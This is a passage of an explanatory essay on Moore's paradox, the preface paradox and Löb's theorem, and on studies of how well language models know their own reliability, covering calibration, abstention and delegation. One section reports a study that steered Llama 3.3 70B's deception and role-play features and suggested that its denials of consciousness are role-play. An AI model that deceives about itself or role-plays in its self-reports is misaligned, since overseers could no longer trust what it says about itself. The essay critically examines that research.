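A model might have learned only to reject a certain string of words. To test this, Zheng and colleagues reworded the second half of the sentence or put other material between the halves. No model family accepted the new versions more often than the originals, although a few individual models did. The judgement therefore doesn't depend on the exact words, but a remembered rule about such sentences would produce the same result.

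The next experiment used the same sentence but changed what Robin was doing. In the new prompt, Robin is in a classroom where students take turns reading a worksheet sentence aloud and then commenting on it. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The comparison prompt has no worksheet and the students only make comments of their own, so Robin is asserting both halves. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models accepted each sentence in the worksheet version.

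| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence, first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not on the worksheet) | −4 | +10 |

If the classroom story only made the models more lenient, they should also have accepted the sentence about Robin's turn much more often. That sentence is a better comparison than the coherent sentences, because the models already accepted most of those, which left less room for an increase. General leniency perhaps explains 10 or 15 points of the 40-point increase without reasoning, and little or none of the increase with reasoning.

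### The same model as speaker and listener

A model could pass all these tests by having memorized that philosophers consider such sentences absurd unless the speaker is reading or reciting. Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether models instead infer the answer from what a speaker would say. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical theory of conversation in which a speaker chooses words to suit a situation and a listener infers the situation from the words. The listener should consider only situations in which the speaker would say the sentence.

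Each model played both roles, in separate prompts:

1. As the speaker, the model read a description of Robin's situation, including the facts, her evidence and what she believed. It then rated from 0 to 10 how likely she was to say each of four things: that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or the Moorean sentence.
2. As the listener, the model read one of these four sentences and descriptions of 12 situations. It rated how likely each situation was to have been Robin's.
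3. The researchers then checked whether the listener considered a situation possible exactly when the speaker would have used the Moorean sentence in it.

The models generated about 10,500 explanations of why Robin might say each sentence, and the researchers grouped these into the 12 situations with the help of another model.

The two roles often disagreed. Usually the listener accepted a situation in which the speaker would not have used the Moorean sentence. Without reasoning, this happened in 2% to 34% of such situations, depending on the model family, and with reasoning in 27% to 58%. Only K2-Horizon's 36-billion-weight model was consistent in every situation both with and without reasoning.

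Many of the disagreements concern people whose beliefs go against their evidence. A visitor to a glass skywalk might have seen the inspection results but still expect the glass to give way. She might say, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." Iskra Fileva and Linda Brakel argue in *Just Another Article on Moore’s Paradox, but We Don’t Believe That* that a person can rationally assert some Moorean sentences, because the evidence for a claim about the world differs from the evidence for a claim about one's own beliefs. The inspection is evidence that the skywalk is safe, while the visitor's own reactions are evidence that she does not believe it is.

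In the speaker role, most of the models predicted that a person who believes the skywalk is unsafe, despite evidence that it is safe, would say it is *not* safe. In the listener role, they attributed the Moorean sentence to such a person.

Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker should say what it believes or what its evidence supports, so the models' choice as speakers isn't clearly wrong. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* reports a study in which 495 participants read about Bob, who has good reason to think that his colleague Jill drives an American car. In one version, she has switched to a German car, but between 75% and 83% of participants in each country still thought Bob should say that she drives an American one. They evidently didn't require a statement to be true, but Bob's belief agrees with his evidence, so the result doesn't show whether belief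 or evidence matters to people when the two conflict.

The mismatch between the two roles may also be smaller than these percentages suggest. Zheng and colleagues counted a sentence as one the speaker would not say if its share of the speaker's ratings fell below a cutoff of 4% to 15%, depending on the model. The cutoff allows for models that give a rating of 1 to things nobody would say. But the Moorean sentence gets low ratings in nearly every situation, and a listener who has just heard it still has to decide which of those situations is most likely.

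Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning shows the problem. As the speaker, it gave the Moorean sentence a 4% share in a situation like the skywalk one, which counted as never. Its shares for that sentence add up to 26% across all 12 situations. A listener who thought the situations equally likely beforehand, and weighed each by these shares, would give the skywalk-like situation 4/26, or about 15%. As the listener, the model gave it 17%, which is close to that. But for the situation in which Robin reads from her notes, the same calculation gives 23% and the model gave 10%, so some of the disagreement is real.

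### Traces that name the paradox

Zheng and colleagues also had another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sort the steps in 1,741 reasoning traces. Moore's paradox appeared by name in 47% of these traces, and the claim that sincere assertion implies belief appeared in 48%. In the tests of rewording and reading aloud, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their traces.

When the sentence had no context, the model cited the paradox or the rule about belief and then answered "no" in 70% of the traces. It interpreted the sentence another way, such as an inner conflict or a quotation, and answered "yes" in 73% of the traces for the skywalk-like case and 83% for the case where Robin reads her notes. The researchers report that none of the traces contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and belief to what she may assert.

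Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The many mentions of Moore make recall very plausible. But the rule that sincere assertion implies belief *is* a requirement on speakers, and a model that applies it to Robin in its trace is reasoning about her, if only briefly. A philosopher who knew the paradox would probably answer much the same way. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the traces may also differ from the calculation that produced the answers. They suggest studying promises and questions next, which would be a stricter test if models have read less about what can make those absurd.

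### The preface paradox

Unlike a Moorean sentence, which disowns one particular claim, an author's warning that a book is bound to contain mistakes doesn't say which claims are wrong. The warning can be entirely reasonable, but *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) points out that it conflicts with the book. The author believes every statement in the book but, having had to correct earlier books, also believes that at least one of its statements is false, and these beliefs cannot all be true.

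If a book makes 100 claims, each is 99% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, then the chance that all the claims are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The author's statement "Something here is wrong" is therefore more likely to be true than not, even though each claim is very likely to be right.

An author who believes only what is at least 99% likely would not believe the warning, which is 63% likely. But with 459 such claims, the chance of at least one error reaches 99%, so the author can believe both the warning and every claim in the book by the same standard.

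These figures depend on the errors being independent. If all 100 claims rest on one source and are either all right or all wrong, the chance that they are all right is 99%. At the opposite extreme, in a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket is 99% likely to lose, but the chance that all of them lose is zero. Confidence in each claim therefore doesn't determine how confident to be in all of them together.

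In 1961, Henry Kyburg used the lottery to argue that it can be rational to believe each of several statements but not rational to believe that they are all true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this view. Many paradoxes consist of a few plausible claims that cannot all be true, and if it is rational to hold inconsistent beliefs, it is unclear why anyone should try to solve these paradoxes. One possible reply is that people can tolerate an inconsistency spread over many beliefs but not one confined to a few.

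If two claims are each 99% likely, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%, so nobody could reasonably believe both and also believe that at least one is false. It takes at least 50 such claims before the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 50%.

Makinson himself took the stricter view that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not, so the author would have to change some of them to make the set rational. He admitted that this was perhaps unwelcome. An author who keeps to probabilities avoids the choice, because 99% confidence in each claim is consistent with 37% confidence that all of them are true.

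### What a disclaimer covers

Makinson's warning covers the body of the book but not itself. Everyday disclaimers are often worded less carefully, and a small difference in what they cover can decide whether they make sense. The table shows which truth value each of four disclaimers can consistently have, depending on the speaker's other statements. "None" means neither true nor false is consistent.

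| Disclaimer | The other statements are all true | Some are true and some false | They are all false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I may be wrong" | true | true | true |
| "Something else I have said is false" | false | true | true |
| "This answer is wrong" (about an answer that includes this sentence) | none | true | true |
| "Everything I say is false" | false | false | none |

"I may be wrong" means only that an error is possible, so it is true as long as the speaker can't rule one out. But Makinson mentions a problem that A. M. MacIver raised in 1956 about people who state a belief and add "but I could be wrong". One can argue that nobody could be in the state of mind this expresses.

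In the third row, an answer counts as wrong if it contains even one false statement. If another statement in the answer is false, the disclaimer is true. If every other statement is true, the disclaimer is paradoxical. The answer is then wrong only if the disclaimer is false, so the disclaimer is true if and only if it is false. "This answer is wrong" is also the liar sentence if it is the whole answer, but an ordinary statement if it refers to an earlier answer.

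The same disclaimer becomes a Curry sentence when it is combined with another claim. Suppose someone answers, "Paris is in France. This answer is wrong." The second sentence means that the two sentences are not both true. This is equivalent to the material conditional "If this sentence is true, then Paris is not in France." The Curry argument then seems to prove that Paris is not in France, and it would refute any other claim in the same way.

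If a speaker lists some facts and then adds "Everything I say is false," that last statement is false rather than paradoxical, because the facts are true.

### Löb's theorem

A formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving statements, can contain statements about itself. Arithmetic, for example, can express "P is provable" for any of its own statements P. One might hope that a system could prove its own soundness, meaning that for every P, if P is provable, then P is true.

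Löb's theorem rules this out. It applies to Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) and to similar systems. If such a system proves "If P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

The proof is the Curry argument with "provable" in place of "true". Assume that the system proves "If P is provable, then P", and let L be a sentence the system proves equivalent to "If L is provable, then P".

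1. Suppose that L is provable.
2. Then "If L is provable, then P" is provable, because it is equivalent to L.
3. "L is provable" is provable too, because the system can check the proof of L.
4. From lines 2 and 3, P is provable.
5. By the assumption about P, it follows that P.
6. Without the supposition in line 1, what remains is: if L is provable, then P. The system can carry out lines 1 to 5 itself, so it proves this statement.
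7. This statement is equivalent to L, so the system proves L, and therefore also proves that L is provable.
8. From lines 6 and 7, the system proves P.

The Curry argument takes for granted the step from "S is true" to S, for any sentence S. The matching step here is line 5, which goes from "P is provable" to P and is justified only by the assumption that if P is provable, then P. The argument therefore shows that the system can prove this assumption only for statements it can prove anyway, and no contradiction follows.

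If P is "0 = 1", a consistent system cannot prove P, so by Löb's theorem it cannot prove "If '0 = 1' is provable, then 0 = 1" either. Since 0 is not 1, this conditional amounts to the claim that "0 = 1" is not provable, which means that the system is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A stronger system may be able to prove that the first one is sound, but it cannot prove its own soundness.

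Löb's theorem doesn't limit statistical confidence. A speaker can say "99% of my answers to questions like this have been right" without guaranteeing that any particular answer is true, and someone can check the claim by counting. A language model is also not the kind of formal system the theorem covers, since its statements don't follow from fixed axioms by rules of proof and may contradict one another.

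The proof fails if "provable" is replaced with "at least 99% likely". Line 4 combines two provable statements to get a third, but if "p" and "if p then q" are each 99% likely, q may be only 98% likely. Small doubts add up in the same way over the many claims in a book, so the author's warning is reasonable.

Probabilities can still cause trouble in a sentence about itself, such as "I give this sentence a probability below 50%." Speakers who know their own probabilities and give it less than 50% can see that it is true, so they should raise the probability. If they give it 50% or more, they can see that it is false, so they should lower it. This happens only because the sentence is about the speaker's confidence in it. A speaker's confidence doesn't affect ordinary facts, such as which city is the capital of Australia.

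## What models know about their own reliability

How often a language model is right about a subject such as chemistry is an ordinary fact, so anyone can count its correct answers and compare the result with its confidence. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models tended to be more confident when they were right, but their confidence matched their accuracy only loosely, and they were usually too confident on hard questions. When they could leave a question to someone else, their choices depended only weakly on whether they could answer it correctly. These tests did not involve liar sentences, and there are good reasons to doubt that a model's skill with paradoxes shows how well it recognizes its own errors.

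### Measuring calibration

A speaker is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points too low |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points too high |
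| 100% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 16 points too high |

The model's average confidence is 84%, and 75% of its answers are right, so it is overconfident by 9 points overall. In this figure, overconfidence in some rows is offset by underconfidence in others. The expected calibration error avoids this by averaging the sizes of the differences in the last column, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 13 points.

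A third measure, the Brier score, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores 1 if the model was certain, 0.64 if it was 80% confident and 0.25 if it was 50% confident. Lower scores are better, and this model's is 0.196.

A second model is also right 75% of the time but gives 75% confidence for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.1875 is slightly better than the first model's. But its confidence doesn't help identify the 25 wrong answers. This resembles the preface paradox, in which an author knows that the book contains errors but not where they are. The first model's confidence helps somewhat, because its 100% answers are right more often than its 50% answers. The AUC measures this difference. With confidence as the score and right answers in place of true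 statements, it is 0.64 for the first model and 0.5, or chance, for the second (counting ties as half).

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this with 11 models, the newest from 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. Stated confidence was too high on hard questions, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, and too low on easy ones, such as science trivia.

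People show the same pattern, which can arise without vanity in both people and models. If confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy, it will fall less than accuracy as questions get harder, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

To vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models also stated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could check these probabilities against American life tables. On average, the models were 34% confident that their guess was within one year, but the true probability was about 10%.

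Averaged over all the margins, the five reasoning models' confidence was 53.5%, close to the true probability of 54.2%. The other six models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 66.5% and a true probability of 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 showed the clearest weakness. Its overconfidence rose almost point for point with the difficulty of the question, so its confidence must have barely changed as questions got harder.

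Good results on this task don't quite show self-knowledge, because a model can work out the right confidence from mortality statistics without any information about itself. With a trivia question, it has to judge whether its own memory is correct.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions that come closer to this. Some required exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. Others were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random among four options and says "25%" each time can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, both 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. One human volunteer,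 with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

The paper concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated, but a tie in Brier scores to three decimal places is weak evidence for this. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, not just calibration, so a model can get a good (low) score even if its confidence is consistently biased. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

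A model's calibration on one test may not carry over to another. In a chart-reading quiz with 102 items, Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found these averages:

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shared first place in ConfidenceBench, was overconfident by more than 13 points. GPT-5.6-sol appeared almost perfectly calibrated, but the quiz was so easy that a model that gave 98% confidence for every answer would have appeared so too. On a harder task, answering questions from a folder of financial documents, GPT-5.6-sol was right 83% of the time even when the folder held only the relevant documents. Sánchez reports that confidence on that task was the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

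### Output probabilities and probes

A researcher can also measure a model's confidence without asking for it, by having the model answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter and checking the probability it gave that letter. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, compared these probabilities with whether the answers were right. For the models whose probabilities were available, the AUC ranged from 0.5 to 0.75, so the probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well at best.

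Output probabilities are less useful for measuring confidence in reasoning models. Once a trace has reached "so the answer is C", the model is nearly certain to output C, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Ackerman found that models in thinking mode assigned very little probability to the other letters. Any uncertainty would have come earlier in the trace. With free-form answers, the probability of a single answer is also split between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "the French capital".

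A third method is to train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be right. This differs from looking for a truth direction because the labels depend on the model. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true regardless of the model, but one model may name the capital correctly while another does not. The probe could still score well without detecting any doubt, just by recognising obscure topics, because questions about obscure towns, for example, are hard for every model. A fair test would compare the probe with a program given only the question. Ackerman cites work by Li Ji-An and colleagues as a sign that models' activations may contain a usable confidence signal, but did not look for one directly.

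### Declining to answer

Most users care less about numbers and probes than about whether a model admits that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, contains factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it cannot give the right answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

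The rate varies widely among leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the other figures, this is enough to work out roughly what three of the models did:

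| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

The last column does not rank the models by self-knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, and a well-calibrated model can have a very high rate. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to each of ten questions, and that this confidence is accurate. If it answers them all, it will get about six right and four wrong, for a net score of about two. Declining them all would score zero, so answering is the better policy under the net score. Its hallucination rate would then be 100%, because every response that wasn't correct would be a wrong answer.

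GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% may therefore reflect poor knowledge of its own limits, a greater tendency to guess, or both. Telling these apart would require making each model answer the questions it declined. If Gemini 4 Argon then got almost all of them wrong, it was right to decline them, but if it answered half correctly, it was just being cautious.

### Delegating to a teammate

In Ackerman's experiments, each model first answered every question in a baseline test, so its answers to the questions it later avoided were on record. It then played a game in which it could either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the aim was to get as many right as possible between them. Before the game, it saw how the teammate had done on similar questions. The model never had to state its confidence, so it gained nothing by imitating the way people talk about their doubts.

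A model could raise a team's accuracy considerably by choosing well which questions to hand to a teammate. If the model and the teammate each answer 60% of questions correctly, handing over questions at random leaves the team at 60%. Handing over exactly the questions the model would get wrong would raise the total to 84%, provided the teammate found those questions no harder than the rest.

The models came from six companies in the United States and China and dated from February 2024 to August 2025. Many delegated more often on questions they had got wrong in the baseline test, but the correlation was weak. It never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. Delegation correlated more strongly, up to nearly 0.5, with how widely the model had spread its output probabilities in the baseline test. So the models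 made some use of an internal signal of doubt, which was an imperfect guide to their errors. Newer models generally did better.

The models also judged questions by their surface features, sometimes wrongly. Several delegated more often when a question called for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than its better player would have alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

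Some of this failure may occur because models use the wrong threshold for answering, even when they detect their own doubt well enough. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same experiments, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed too many questions to a teammate, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too many themselves. The pattern was much the same when the models had no teammate and could skip questions instead.

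A second game tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. The model saw a question from the baseline test, was told that its earlier answer was wrong, and had to choose a different answer without seeing the earlier one. To succeed, it had to work out what it would normally say and avoid it. In a neutral version, Ackerman told the model instead that its earlier answer had been lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), none of the simpler explanations, such as choosing at random, could account for the result on either set of questions.

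### When a prompt changes what a model says about itself

These studies could check a model's confidence against correct answers. Claims about inner experience can't be checked this way, which makes the results of *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* much harder to interpret. One experiment prompted seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input. The models then worked on 50 puzzles, such as finding a married bachelor, and wrote a reflection on each. In the control conditions, they wrote about Roman history or generated ideas about consciousness before the puzzles, or went straight to the puzzles.

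Another language model rated each reflection from 1 to 5 for introspective quality. Reflections written after the self-referential prompt averaged higher than those in each of the three control conditions, by margins far too large to be due to chance.

This has less to do with the liar than the word "paradox" suggests. Most of the 50 puzzles are contradictory requests, such as one for a married bachelor, and none is a liar sentence. Only two are clearly requests for text about itself: a paragraph that claims to be both the shortest and the longest in existence, and a statement that says it is consistent but also that it contradicts itself. The earlier prompt contained the self-reference, which concerned attention rather than truth.

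The rating scale also favoured the self-referential prompt. It gave the lowest mark to purely conceptual reflections and the highest to rich descriptions of a present, first-person feeling. The prompt had told the models to stay with the present state and avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", so a model that kept following its instructions would get a higher rating, whatever was happening inside it.

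Another experiment in the paper seems to offer a link to reliability. The researchers adjusted features in Llama 3.3 70B that they associated with deception and role-play. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. Suppressing the features also produced more truthful answers than amplifying them on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (44% against 20%). The researchers suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious, rather than when it claims to be.

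That doesn't follow from the scores. A change can make a model better at rejecting misconceptions about health or law without making its statements about itself more accurate. The scores also compare suppressing the features with amplifying them, so the gap could come largely from amplification making the answers worse. The researchers acknowledge that models might produce such reports by drawing on human descriptions of experience in their training text. A prompt that changes a model's account of itself doesn't necessarily make the account more accurate. Evidence of better accuracy would be that the new account predicts something, such as which questions the model will get wrong.

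### From paradoxes to reliability

A model that handles paradoxes well might also have some insight into its own reliability, since both tasks seem to require checking whether an answer can be settled. A model that stops at the first supposition that works may fall for the collapse illusion, and one that stops at the first answer it produces could be overconfident. If models have a general habit of looking for alternatives, or lack one, that should affect their performance on both tasks.

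The liar sentence has no consistent truth value, whoever evaluates it, but the right confidence in an answer depends on who is answering. Suppose two models both label the liar sentence correctly, but one is right on about 90% of medical questions and the other on about 50%. If both give 90% confidence in their medical answers, the first is calibrated and the second is badly overconfident. The liar sentence gives neither model any information about how accurate its medical answers are.

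A speaker who knew every fact would still call the truth-teller underdetermined, but would never need to say "I don't know". A short program can sort all of Bae's circular systems correctly by trying every assignment of truth values, although it produces no confidence estimate.

A model can also label a famous paradox from memory, much as the models that Zheng and colleagues tested cited Moore's paradox by name. Memory is less useful for estimating the model's own error rate, because its training text may describe how often earlier models were wrong but cannot include test results for the finished model.

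Bae's and Lee's experiments recorded how models labelled paradoxes, while the calibration studies used other kinds of question, so they cannot show whether the ability to label paradoxes goes with good calibration. The closest overlap is anecdotal. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best calibration score in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, yet in Opper's demonstration they first gave opposite verdicts on "This statement is false". This illustrates how models with equal calibration scores can treat the liar very differently, but two models and one vote are too little evidence for a general conclusion.

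A more informative test than comparing more models on both tasks would be to train one model on circular systems until it stopped reporting phantom paradoxes, then check whether its confidence in factual answers had become more accurate. That confidence should improve if the two abilities share a habit of checking alternatives. A control model trained for just as long on grounded puzzles would show whether any improvement came from the circular systems or from general reasoning practice. Comparing more models would not be enough because stronger models are likely to do better at almost everything.

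### A probability that defeats itself

A sentence about the speaker's own confidence in that sentence involves both paradox and calibration. Suppose someone asks a model for the probability that the statement "You will give this statement a probability below one half" is true. The model's reply determines whether the statement is true, and the table shows the Brier score for each reply.

| Stated probability | The statement is | Cost |
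|---|---|---|
| 0% | true | 1.00 |
| 30% | true | 0.49 |
| 49% | true | 0.26 |
| 50% | false | 0.25 |
| 70% | false | 0.49 |
| 100% | false | 1.00 |

The right reply would have been 100% whenever the statement is true and 0% whenever it is false, so no stated probability is calibrated, just as no truth value is consistent for the liar. The truth-teller also has a counterpart: "You will give this statement a probability of at least one half." A reply of 100% makes this statement true and a reply of 0% makes it false, so both replies are calibrated and there is no reason to prefer either.

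The best reply to the first statement is exactly 50%, but a model that knows it is about to give that reply can be certain that the statement is false. Under the Brier score, a speaker normally minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. That guarantee doesn't apply here because the report affects the outcome.

Some summary measures would not reveal the problem. Suppose a model is asked the question many times and replies "49%" half the time and "50%" the other half. The statement is about the model's reply each time, and it is true whenever the model replies 49% and false whenever it replies 50%. Average confidence is 49.5% and the statement is true 50% of the time, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated even though its two replies perfectly separate the true cases from the false ones, with the lower rating always going to the true ones.

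Philosophers have studied such cases as a problem about rational belief. In a 2005 paper, *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Andy Egan and Adam Elga considered people who learn that they are anti-experts, meaning that they tend to be confident of things that are false. Someone whose yes-or-no answers are right only half the time should lose confidence in them, but someone whose answers are wrong 90% of the time can reverse them and be right 90% of the time. Egan and Elga argued that a rational person cannot stay confident of being an anti-expert, because the discovery is a reason to change the false beliefs. This remedy fails for the self-defeating statement, because reversing the reply also changes whether the statement is true.

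Michael Caie drew a more radical conclusion in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013). The laws of probability require the probabilities of a statement and its denial to add up to 100%. For the self-defeating statement, the most accurate choice that obeys this rule is 50% for each, with a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Giving 50% to the statement and 100% to its denial reduces the penalty to 0.25, because the denial is then true. So a thinker who cares only about accuracy would do better to break the rule. Caie took this to undermine a well-known argument that accuracy requires beliefs to obey the laws of probability.

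One may object that choosing a belief because of the fact it will bring about makes the world fit the belief, when beliefs should follow the evidence. But following the evidence doesn't produce a calibrated answer here. Someone who does so has to keep changing their reply, because any reply they settle on will be wrong.

A similar loop could arise without a self-referential sentence. Suppose a model looks up an answer whenever its stated confidence in its final answer is below 50%, and otherwise relies on memory. On some difficult topic, it is right 95% of the time when it looks things up and 30% of the time when it doesn't. No stated confidence in the final answer is then calibrated, because anything below 50% leads to 95% accuracy and anything else leads to 30% accuracy. Asking for the model's confidence in its answer from memory, before it decides whether to look anything up, avoids the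 loop. The correct response is then 30%, and it stays correct even though it triggers a lookup, because the lookup doesn't affect the accuracy of the answer from memory.
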